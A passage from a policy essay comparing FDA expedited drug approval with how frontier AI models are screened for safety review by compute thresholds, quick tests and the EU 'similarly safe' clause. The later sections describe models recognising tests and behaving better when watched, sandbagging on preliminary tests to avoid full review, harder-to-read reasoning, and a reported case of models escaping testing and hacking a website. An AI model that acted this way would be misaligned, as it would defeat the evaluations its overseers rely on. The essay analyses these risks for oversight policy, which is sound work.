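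Much of that gap could come from when the trials started. If every trial took five years, one that started two years before approval would end three years after it, and one that started six months after approval would end five and a half years after it. That difference is about as large as the real gap, though neither trial is faster. Patients would still benefit from the earlier start because they would spend less time taking an unproven drug, but they would lose some of that benefit if companies met the requirement by applying for approval later.

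Using the new power would also have changed the timing of only about a fifth of the 102 trials, because 81 had already started by the time of approval.

The same study found that drugs with a boxed warning took a median of 4.6 years to reach full approval, compared with 2.9 years for the others. Drugs whose confirmatory trials showed longer survival took 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 for the rest. Companies may hurry less when they expect bad results, as a commenter warned the FDA in 1992. But a weaker drug also needs a larger or longer trial to show any effect, so a delay isn't proof of bad faith, though it is still a useful warning to a doctor choosing between drugs.

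More recent figures are fairly encouraging. In *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano searched the FDA's database for confirmatory trials that were due before the end of 2025 and still unfinished. They found 24, of which 20 were for cancer drugs. The median delay was 4.6 months, and 7 trials were more than a year late. Deshmukh and colleagues had also found 24 overdue trials in September 2021, but with a median delay of 1.8 years. The two studies did not cover the same set of approvals, so the comparison is rough.

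Dardouri and DiStefano also estimated how many Americans qualified for each drug while its trial was late. They started with the number of people who had the disease and narrowed it to those who fit the approved use. The estimates ranged from about 334 people for a treatment for synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer, to between 33,700 and 36,500 for the lung cancer drug adagrasib. The number who took each drug will be smaller.

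Withdrawals have become more common too. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six cancer uses withdrawn between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since. But the FDA had begun to review its old cancer approvals before Congress acted, so the statute can't explain all of the increase. None of these studies compares drugs approved before December 2022 with drugs approved after it.

In January 2025 the health department's Inspector General published a review of the FDA's decisions on 24 drugs with accelerated approval and raised concerns about three of them: aducanumab, eteplirsen and Makena. The FDA had approved all three before the reform, and each approval involved the kind of judgment about evidence that the new rules on trials leave to the agency.

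### Elevidys

Elevidys shows how much still depends on that judgment. It is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy from Sarepta, which also makes eteplirsen for the same disease. A single infusion delivers a gene for a shortened form of dystrophin. The FDA granted Elevidys accelerated approval in 2023 for young children who could still walk, and Sarepta charged $3.2 million per patient.

The confirmatory trial for Elevidys was already running when the FDA approved the drug, and it reported within months, as the reform intends. It missed its main goal, an improvement in overall movement, though some secondary measures looked better. In 2024 the FDA nonetheless widened the drug's use, granting full approval for patients who could walk and extending accelerated approval to those who could not.

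Several patients then died of acute liver failure, including two teenagers who could no longer walk and had qualified only because of the wider label. In July 2025 the FDA demanded that Sarepta stop all shipments of the drug. Parents protested, and the agency soon allowed treatment to resume for patients who could walk.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues criticise the FDA for acting so abruptly instead of using the withdrawal procedure, which gives families time to comment and prepare. Their point about trust is fair, since the agency had to reverse part of its decision within days. But a procedure that took seven months for Pepaxto is too slow for a treatment that can destroy a patient's liver within weeks. Withdrawal is also less useful for gene therapies in general, because a patient who has already had the infusion cannot stop treatment when a trial fails, as a patient taking pills can.

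### Objections to tighter rules

Kaltenboeck and colleagues wrote their April 2026 paper for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American organisation that assesses whether drugs are worth their price. They interviewed 15 people from drug companies, insurers, patient groups and similar bodies, and discussed their proposals at a two-day meeting with leaders of 29 companies. The drug companies they spoke to did not much mind having to start trials earlier, and most agreed that doing so helps recruitment.

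Companies and patients object more strongly to losing flexibility, or to insurers refusing to pay for a drug the FDA has approved. Many interviewees called accelerated approval the FDA's "last line of defense" against the more radical idea of approving drugs once they seem safe and relying on the market to show whether they work. All the interviewees rejected that idea. Insurers might not have to cover such drugs, so only rich patients could buy them, and companies would have little reason to test them further. On the "last line of defense" view, an expedited lane that is too strict invites pressure to stop requiring evidence that drugs work.

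Rare diseases provide the other main argument. There may be too few patients for a large trial, and little research on which measurements predict how they will fare. Many of the companies are small and depend on investors who provide money only as trials progress. Stealth BioTherapeutics applied in 2021 for approval of elamipretide, a drug for Barth syndrome, which weakens the heart and muscles of boys. The FDA refused to review the application because the randomised part of the trial had found no benefit, and recommended a new trial. The company instead reapplied in 2024 with longer follow-up of the same patients, and the FDA granted accelerated approval in 2025. The drug's supporters can say that a new trial might never have recruited enough boys, but the only randomised comparison found no benefit.

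Some drugs for rare diseases do not need a lower standard for approval. Nusinersen, which treats the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy, won ordinary approval because its effect was large enough to show in a proper trial.

ICER's paper proposes changes in five areas: better evidence at approval, more openness about decisions, better information for patients and doctors, payment that reflects the evidence, and stronger enforcement. It also proposes waiving patients' share of the cost. The people interviewed thought a large effect on the surrogate was a good sign that a drug would later be shown to work. They considered a small effect a bad sign, along with using the lane to salvage a drug that had failed to qualify for full approval. Eteplirsen and aducanumab would have done badly by these criteria. Key FDA staff had wanted dystrophin to reach at least 10% of the normal level,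 far more than eteplirsen achieved. A later official would find it harder to set aside a minimum effect size that had been agreed before the results were known.

### The national priority voucher

Makary's lane, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, aims for a review of one to two months instead of the usual six to ten. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists five priorities, and a drug can qualify by serving any one of them: responding to a public health crisis, offering an innovative breakthrough, meeting a large unmet medical need, moving production to the United States, or improving affordability.

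Drugs qualified for earlier expedited lanes because of what they might do for patients. A drug can also qualify for this one because its maker has cut the price or built an American factory, though neither affects whether the drug works or how urgently patients need it.

The FDA says that voucher drugs must meet the same legal standard as any others. Companies send data in stages before the formal application and have more contact with reviewers. According to FDA's *FAQs*, a council of senior officials discusses each drug with its reviewers and makes a recommendation, but the relevant FDA centre decides in the usual way. But in January, current and former staff told Associated Press (2026) that the council decided by vote and that the reviewers had no vote. The agency published a manual on the council that month, so the practice may have changed.

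Officials first described a pilot of no more than five drugs, but it grew quickly. They had awarded 18 vouchers by January 2026 and 22 by May. A company could apply with a 350-word statement. Companies didn't always need to apply, because senior officials began contacting them directly. In one case, the FDA's reviewers learned from the company that officials had contacted it.

The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group that opposes the programme, tried to find out why each drug had been chosen but could not establish a reason for 13 of the 22 (CSPI, 2026). That count is a little harsh, since the FDA's announcement for one of the 13, a combination of two myeloma drugs, cited strong results from a phase 3 trial. CSPI's records of the first seven approvals show how varied the drugs in the lane were.

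| Drug | Use | Priority the FDA cited | Days from voucher to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentin XR | Bacterial infections | US manufacturing | 54 |
| Zongertinib | Lung cancer | None found | 112 |
| Teclistamab with daratumumab | Multiple myeloma | None found | 80 |
| Wegovy, higher dose | Obesity | Price, US manufacturing, unmet need | 133 |
| Orforglipron | Obesity | Price, US manufacturing, unmet need | 146 |
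| Otarmeni | Genetic hearing loss | Price | 189 |
| Zenocutuzumab | Bile duct cancer | None found | 3 |

The 102-day average measures the time since a company got its voucher, not the length of the review. Some companies had yet to apply when they got their vouchers. Zenocutuzumab's review must have been almost over, so its voucher can hardly have saved any time. Staff also told the Associated Press that they had nominated some of the early drugs because they could review them quickly, which would make the lane look faster than it was.

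Ten of the 22 drugs belong to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. FDA staff had to rush to vet vouchers for Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk in time for the president's news conference announcing the two companies' price cuts. In April 2026 President Trump ordered the agency to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and six days later it awarded three. Companies therefore had reasons to seek faster review, and officials had reasons to grant it, that were unrelated to the evidence, though this does not prove that a bad drug got through.

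### Disputed reviews

Orforglipron, Lilly's obesity pill, caused the most worry inside the agency. The FDA normally takes 60 days to check that an application is complete before the review begins. Lilly wanted this done in one week, and they agreed on two weeks. One person involved told the Associated Press that data on the drug's chemistry seemed to be missing, and that a senior official had said it was acceptable to overlook the regulations if the science was sound. A health department spokesman said reviewers could adjust their timelines. The FDA approved the pill on 1 April 2026, nearly five months after awarding the voucher.

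Reviewers slowed down when they found problems. Reuters reported in January that they had delayed a decision on Tzield, a diabetes drug from Sanofi, by more than a month after reports of serious side effects and a death that the agency considered related to treatment. They also delayed a decision on bitopertin, a drug for a rare blood disorder that makes sunlight painful, because of doubts about the trial data and a possible risk of abuse. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the delays a very good sign.

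The FDA rejected bitopertin after four months. BioSpace's *Disc's FDA Rejection Raises Questions About Commissioner's Vouchers* points out that the rejection relied on information the agency already had when it awarded the voucher. The reviewers caught a weak application that the people who chose it for the lane had missed. In May, Sanofi reportedly asked to take Tzield out of the programme because a political appointee had interfered in the review. Companies rarely give up a faster review, and Sanofi's request suggests that the harm from the lane's reputation had begun to outweigh the time saved.

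The main argument for the vouchers is that they save time. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) cites a Reuters finding that several drugs were approved eight months or more sooner than they otherwise would have been. A faster decision on a drug that has already done well in a phase 3 trial, like the myeloma combination, can help patients without lowering the standard of evidence. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, was unpersuaded and called the one-to-two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program* reports that industry groups asked for more openness and a plan to turn the pilot into a full programme.

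### The vouchers in December 2026

Makary resigned in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. In November, Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme, but the health department said the pilot was continuing. Reuters counted 12 approvals among the 22 drugs, while the agency's own page lists 11. Career scientists have taken back control of the timetable for the remaining nine. The council did not vet two of the drugs approved over the summer, a cholesterol pill and a treatment for pancreatic cancer.

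On 1 December, the White House again made Sara Brenner acting FDA commissioner. The Associated Press reported that Brenner, as deputy commissioner in 2025, had declined to sign voucher approvals after looking into the legal risks. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term.

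Dan Troy, a former chief lawyer of the FDA, had said the vouchers might not last because no statute or regulation supported them. He thought the commissioner could create such a programme, but a successor could end it just as easily. The 2022 reform is slower, but it remains in force whoever runs the agency. It applies only to accelerated approval, so it gave the FDA no rules for choosing voucher drugs or for publishing its reasons.

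### Reviewers' time

The FDA can also grant accelerated approval to a voucher drug, as it did for zongertinib and Otarmeni. It can therefore review a drug in weeks and approve it on a surrogate endpoint, which leaves reviewers very little time to judge whether the surrogate is convincing and whether the confirmatory trial is properly under way.

The voucher requires the same work in fewer weeks, so other drugs have to wait and reviewers are not freed for harder cases. CSPI cites news reports that the FDA's dermatology division had to work only on bitopertin and still needed more time. Meanwhile, a fifth of the drug centre's staff had left within a year. The remaining staff must also read the half-yearly reports that Congress ordered in 2022 and decide which overdue trials to pursue.

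## AI models sorted by computing power and quick tests, 2023 to 2026

Developers of frontier models began writing their own review rules in 2023, when no government agency had to approve a model before release. Anthropic published the first such policy that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. The policies describe a long and costly assessment, and nine of the twelve also specify when a model must undergo some or all of it.

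### What a full review contains

The main task is to find out whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Most policies concentrate on the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, help someone carry out a cyberattack, or automate AI research. Anthropic's weapons threshold in 2025, for example, was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it.

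Testers usually begin with automated questions and then move on to slower work. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, for how much it helped novices, how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and how it scored on a public set of biology problems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a more demanding experiment in which novices simulate the central steps of a biological attack with and without the model, to measure how much it raises their success rate.

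Testers also have to bring out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation. A model that refuses to answer a dangerous question may still be able to answer it, so testers may retrain it to stop refusing, write better prompts or connect it to software tools. Seven of the twelve policies commit the company to elicitation.

If the model has reached a threshold, the company decides whether its safeguards against misuse are good enough and whether someone could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Many developers then publish their findings in a system card, a document released with the model.

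Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, shows roughly how much work a thorough assessment had become. Its section on misaligned models alone runs to more than 60 pages and defends eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. METR examined the section on automated research, with access to extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

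Few companies could do all this for every release. Anthropic alone brought out at least five models between April and November 2026.

### How the triggers changed

The early policies relied on numbers, mostly measures of effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better methods. If a new technique gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles without any extra hardware.

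| Developer | Trigger in the first policy | Trigger in a later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Effective compute up 4 times, or three months (September 2023) | "Notably more capable": effective compute up 4 times, or six months of improvements (version 2.2, 2025) |
| OpenAI | Effective compute up more than 2 times, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (December 2023) | A "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address (version 2, April 2025) |
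| Google DeepMind | Effective compute up 6 times, or three months of fine-tuning progress (May 2024) | "Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" (version 3.0, September 2025) |

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, each model first got a preliminary assessment of whether it was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if it met either condition in the table, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could order a comprehensive assessment even if it met neither. Otherwise, the policy said, "no further testing is necessary".

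Each new model was compared with the last one that had a full assessment, which might not be the last one released. This is a good feature because small improvements add up. If each new model had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the third would have 3.4 times as much as the last fully assessed model and the fourth 5.1 times, so the fourth would need full review.

Anthropic extended the time limit from three months to six in October 2024, saying that the shorter one risked rushed and poorer testing. It also admitted that it had once finished a set of evaluations three days late. The worry about haste is reasonable, given evidence that drugs approved close to an FDA deadline had more safety problems later. But a longer interval also gives people more time to find new ways of using a model before anyone re-examines it.

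OpenAI's second version covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as updates and smaller copies with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". It doesn't define "frontier model" or such increases numerically, so someone at OpenAI has to forecast a model's capabilities to decide how thoroughly to test them. Google DeepMind assesses the first release of each new frontier model and uses automated benchmarks to decide whether later versions have improved enough to need another assessment.

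Other companies chose simpler triggers. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, promised a full system of dangerous-capability tests once its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. Microsoft runs a preliminary assessment during training, after training and before release, and then at least every six months. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI also allows light tests at chosen trigger points, but calls for a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. Some models that resemble an earlier one have an easier route.

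Replacing numbers with phrases has some merit, since a number tied to computation becomes misleading when ability no longer tracks computation. But it makes the companies' decisions harder to check. An outsider with access to the records could verify a fourfold increase in effective compute, whereas "material" can be interpreted as loosely as the FDA's "reasonably likely" was. Anthropic partly avoided this problem in February 2026, when the third version of its policy called for a risk report every three to six months, a schedule that does not require anyone to judge how much a model has improved.

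### GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate one. A month later, when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass the company's o3 model in intelligence. OpenAI had published a system card for o3 on 16 April.

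This argument is fair for dangers that grow with ability. If o3 could not help a novice make a weapon, a weaker model probably could not either. But it is a poor guide to how a model behaves, because a less able model may be easier to misuse. Within days of GPT-4.1's release, the security company SplxAI ran about 1,000 simulated cases and found that the model wandered off topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than the older GPT-4o. Owain Evans, an AI researcher in Oxford, reported that GPT-4.1 also gave more malicious answers than GPT-4o after training on insecure code.

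Neither finding was catastrophic, and a system card might not have included either one. The missing card doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped the tests, since the company could have run them without publishing the results, but its customers had no way to find out what it had checked.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. The company said that the release was "experimental" and that documentation would come with general availability. That label described Google's plans for the product, but the public was already using the model, and the label did not change any danger it posed.

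### Computing power as a legal line

Governments mostly sorted models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

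In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, with the same 10²⁶ threshold.

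SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its computing threshold covers the operations in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish some basic information when releasing it. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds for its main duties.

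Neither law makes a developer wait for approval. If a model stays below the threshold, its developer avoids the legal duty to document it, however capable the model is. The developer may still review the model, and Anthropic has regularly published system cards, but the reasons for doing so would then be reputation and the company's own policy, which it could change.

Whatever threshold a law uses, a check at release comes too late for a model that does its damage during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it. SB 53 had not covered the incident, an omission that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called a mistake, according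 to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

### Why computing power says less than it did

Computing power used to be a sensible proxy for a model's capability. For most of the early 2020s, each major model used far more computation and data than the one before, and performance improved so regularly that researchers described the gains with scaling laws. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how confidence in scaling weakened after OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 disappointed many people in February 2025.

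Around the same time, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model, that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison, 2025).

Some may have been, but the line still excluded most of them nearly two years later. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He was replying, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that companies limit themselves according to a different measure. According to the summary in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan explained that training methods have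 improved so fast that the amount of computation no longer indicates what a model can do.

The word "most" allows for exceptions. On *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion page on the forum LessWrong, one commenter noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be above the 10²⁶ line. If either is, Anthropic counts as a frontier developer, though its duties would apply only to the models above the line. According to the same page, Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so the company did not get under 10²⁶ by leaving out the later stages of training.

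At about the same time, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on X that people often overestimate how much computation it takes to train the company's models. A regulator checking whether a model was over the computing threshold would therefore depend on the developer's own count.

### What a sixfold gain does to a fixed line

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. If that rate holds, the computation needed after *t* years is the original amount divided by 6<sup>*t*</sup>.

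| Years since the line was drawn | Operations needed for the ability that first took 10²⁶ | Original operations that a model just under the line can match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |

After one year, a developer could use a fifth of the legal computing limit and still produce a model more capable than the weakest one the law was meant to catch. After two years, it would need less than 3% of the limit. A model just under the limit would by then be as capable as one that used 36 times the limit when legislators set it. The unchanged law would apply only to models far more powerful than the ones they had in mind.

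Legislators would have to divide the computing threshold by six every year to keep it at the same level of ability. Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Cutting the threshold tenfold, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, would offset about 15 months of progress at that rate. The US government first used 10²⁶ more than three years ago, so even the lower threshold would not restore the level of ability that 10²⁶ represented then.

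The sixfold figure is an average drawn from benchmark scores, and the computation needed for dangerous abilities may fall at a different rate. A model trained with fewer operations may also match an older one on reasoning tests while knowing fewer facts. Still, it is hard to dispute that the computation needed for a given ability is falling, and even a threefold gain a year would reduce it to a ninth in two years.

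Effective compute is a more reliable measure because it rises when algorithms improve. At the same sixfold rate, a developer that bought no more chips would reach Anthropic's fourfold trigger in about nine months, after the policy's six-month limit had expired.

### Gains that come after pretraining

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and developers can measure its progress with the loss, a number that falls as its predictions improve. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for success. Companies have found that this second stage can add a great deal of ability without changing the pretraining loss.

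Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3. A screen based on pretraining loss would have sent GPT-4.5 to full review and let the stronger o3 through. The comparison between companies is rough because Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's in different configurations.

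The legal threshold avoids part of this problem by counting reinforcement learning. But it counts an operation used for reinforcement learning the same as one used for pretraining, even though it may add more or less ability.

Size may be a misleading guide to some hazards. Anthropic ran automated tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct its developers don't want, on four models that had gone through the same later training. Lower scores are better, and 凤凰网 reports 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 (the smallest), 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (the largest). If reviewers screened by size, they would look most closely at the model that behaved best. That may still be the right choice, because a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. Kaplan called the evidence preliminary, and one reason for caution is that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four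 to notice it was being tested.

### Abilities that quick tests miss

A preliminary test is usually a set of automated questions given to the model largely as it is. Users have months to find better prompts, and they can give the model tools such as a web browser or a program that lets it work through a long task in steps.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques of this kind and converts each gain into the increase in training computation that would have had the same effect. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than twentyfold. Those that required extra training typically used less than 1% of the original training computation. By these estimates, a single good technique could push a model past Anthropic's fourfold trigger after the company had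 decided that no further testing was necessary.

Anthropic admitted that it could not precisely measure the effect of such improvements, so its policy set a time limit of six calendar months instead. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in use. This also applies to full review, but a quick test gives a lower bound that is further below what the model can do.

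Outside testers who can use only the public version of a model cannot easily tell whether it refuses a question because it lacks the knowledge to answer or because it has been trained to withhold it. If the model does have the knowledge, an attacker who later bypassed the refusals or stole the weights could obtain it.

### Models that recognise a test

All these tests rely on a model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, not far below the human score of 0.92.

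OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, studied whether this recognition changes what a model does. Their September 2025 paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, describes scenarios in which a model could secretly break rules, for example by lying or sabotaging a task. OpenAI's o3 did so in 13% of cases. After it learned in training to reason about rules against deception, the rate fell to 0.4%.

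The researchers concluded that some of this improvement might have come from models behaving better because they thought they were being tested. They had read the models' chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers, and often found remarks about being in a test. When they altered this reasoning to make a model more aware of the test, it broke the rules less often, and when they made it less aware, it broke them more often.

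The method depends on being able to read a model's reasoning, and this may be getting harder. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has since reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, is somewhat less legible, and that models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning as their pretraining improves. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Anthropic's August risk report lists as one limit of its assessment that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

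Full review can go wrong in the same way, so closing the expedited lane would not remove the problem. But quick tests are probably easier for a model to recognise, since many use the format of published exams, while a full review gives testers time to build realistic situations and study the model's reasoning. A preliminary test also determines whether the full review happens. A model that deliberately did badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging, could avoid the assessment most likely to expose the deception. Unlike a model, a drug cannot influence which lane it enters, although its manufacturer can.

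### The defence of simple triggers

A crude trigger takes little effort to apply and saves valuable time. Few experts can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and most chatbot updates do not change the answer. As with OSHA's workplace inspections, it makes sense to spend those experts' time where it is likely to prevent the most harm.

A computing threshold is also predictable, because a developer can estimate how many operations a training run will need before it starts. That leaves months to prepare tests and tighten security, whereas benchmark scores are available only once there is a model to test. Developers also don't cross 10²⁶ operations by accident, so there are few disputes about which lane a model belongs in.

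The compute threshold also spares small developers. University laboratories and most start-ups cannot afford 10²⁶ operations, and the revenue test relieves smaller companies that can of the heaviest duties. Keeping the threshold up to date would erode this advantage. If legislators cut it sixfold each year to track a constant level of ability, it will cover developers with smaller and smaller budgets. Legislators will then have to either let those developers build models that once counted as dangerous or ask them for paperwork designed for companies with billions of dollars. A revenue test favours small developers, but a rogue model does just as much damage when its developer has little money.

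Supporters of the state laws can reply that the laws are only a beginning. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, calls required transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and lists which companies to cover among the decisions California has to make in implementing the law. On 18 November 2026 the state announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

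Anthropic's own policy did not depend on the legal line, so Kaplan's disclosure does not show that a dangerous model escaped review. When a company uses several triggers, one can also catch a model that another misses. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a full assessment if a model's effective compute had grown at least fourfold, six months of improvements had built up, or the responsible officer saw a reason to step in. Even so, a model that became dangerous through better tools a month after the last assessment could have been in use for another five months before the time limit forced a new assessment.

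## Passing by resemblance to an earlier product, 1976 to 2026

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. One clause gives an easier route to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, known as the reference model. The new model gets less outside scrutiny because it resembles a model the developer already knows about. The United States has let medical devices onto the market in much the same way since 1976, and the results over fifty years show when the method works and when it fails.

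### The European clause

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out the conditions in an appendix to the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk", and the AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk if the computation used to train it exceeds a threshold.

A reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have passed a full risk assessment, with the report received by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer must also know the model's design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards well. Under the code, developers are presumed to know their own models this well, but a developer that wants to use another company's model needs everything a full assessment would require, including the weights. There must also be no other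 good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- After working through the possible risks, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
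- The developer knows of no difference between the models, for example in behaviour or safeguards, that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

The developer must allow a safety margin for gaps in its information and errors in its measurements. It also makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model can count as similarly safe for weapons but not for cyberattacks. The code names four risks that every developer must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation.

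| Duty | Usual rule | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Qualified independent evaluators test the model, if the developer can find any | Not required |
| Outside testing after release | Independent evaluators get free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required |
| Updating the report to the AI Office | At least every six months for the developer's most capable models | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
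| Publishing a summary of the report | Required where it helps to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |

If all of a company's models qualify, it does not have to publish a summary of its safety framework either.

The developer still has to identify the risks, run its own evaluations and send the AI Office a report before release explaining why both models meet the conditions. All the duties in the table let outsiders check the company's work, so the clause mostly removes outside checks. This matters mainly when the comparison is wrong, because the AI Office may then be the only outsider able to notice, and it has to rely on the developer's own account.

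If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the code requires the developer to find another suitable reference or carry out the steps it skipped within six months. That is a long time for a model that millions of people may be using, but US device law has no comparable rule.

The chapter also exempts developers from having to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than at least one model that anybody can download. The reasoning is sound, since a thief would gain little. But the exemption covers more models each time somebody releases a stronger open one, without any change to the text.

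### Three sizes of one model

Suppose a developer releases a model in three sizes. Outside testers examine the large one, and the developer concludes that its risks are acceptable. The small one is a compressed copy that scores lower on every relevant test, so it can probably skip outside testing.

The medium model is harder to classify. It knows less biology than the large model and is less persuasive, but extra training has made it better at finding flaws in software. It can therefore take the easier route for weapons and manipulation, but outside testers still have to examine it for cyberattacks. Whether it can take the easier route for loss of control depends on how it behaves, which lightweight benchmarks do little to measure. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared widely used benchmarks with the code's list of dangerous abilities and tendencies, and found no questions on some of the most worrying,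 such as evading human oversight. Equal scores on such benchmarks therefore don't show that two models pose the same risk of loss of control.

A case close to the medium one arose in December 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Flash, a faster and cheaper relative of Gemini 3 Pro. Google had tested Pro for dangerous abilities and found that it reached none of the company's capability thresholds. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), Flash was "less capable" than Pro, so the company could rely on Pro's results. Yet Google's *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you* described Flash to developers as better than Pro at agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task by itself. Flash scored 78% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

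Both statements can be true, because a model can be weaker overall and still be better at one thing. Flash's lead on a coding benchmark does not mean it was better at hacking, but programming skill is relevant to cyberattacks, which are among the risks Google tests for. The card does not compare the two models on dangerous tasks, so a reader cannot tell whether Google considered how the coding lead might affect that risk.

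### Whether developers use the clause

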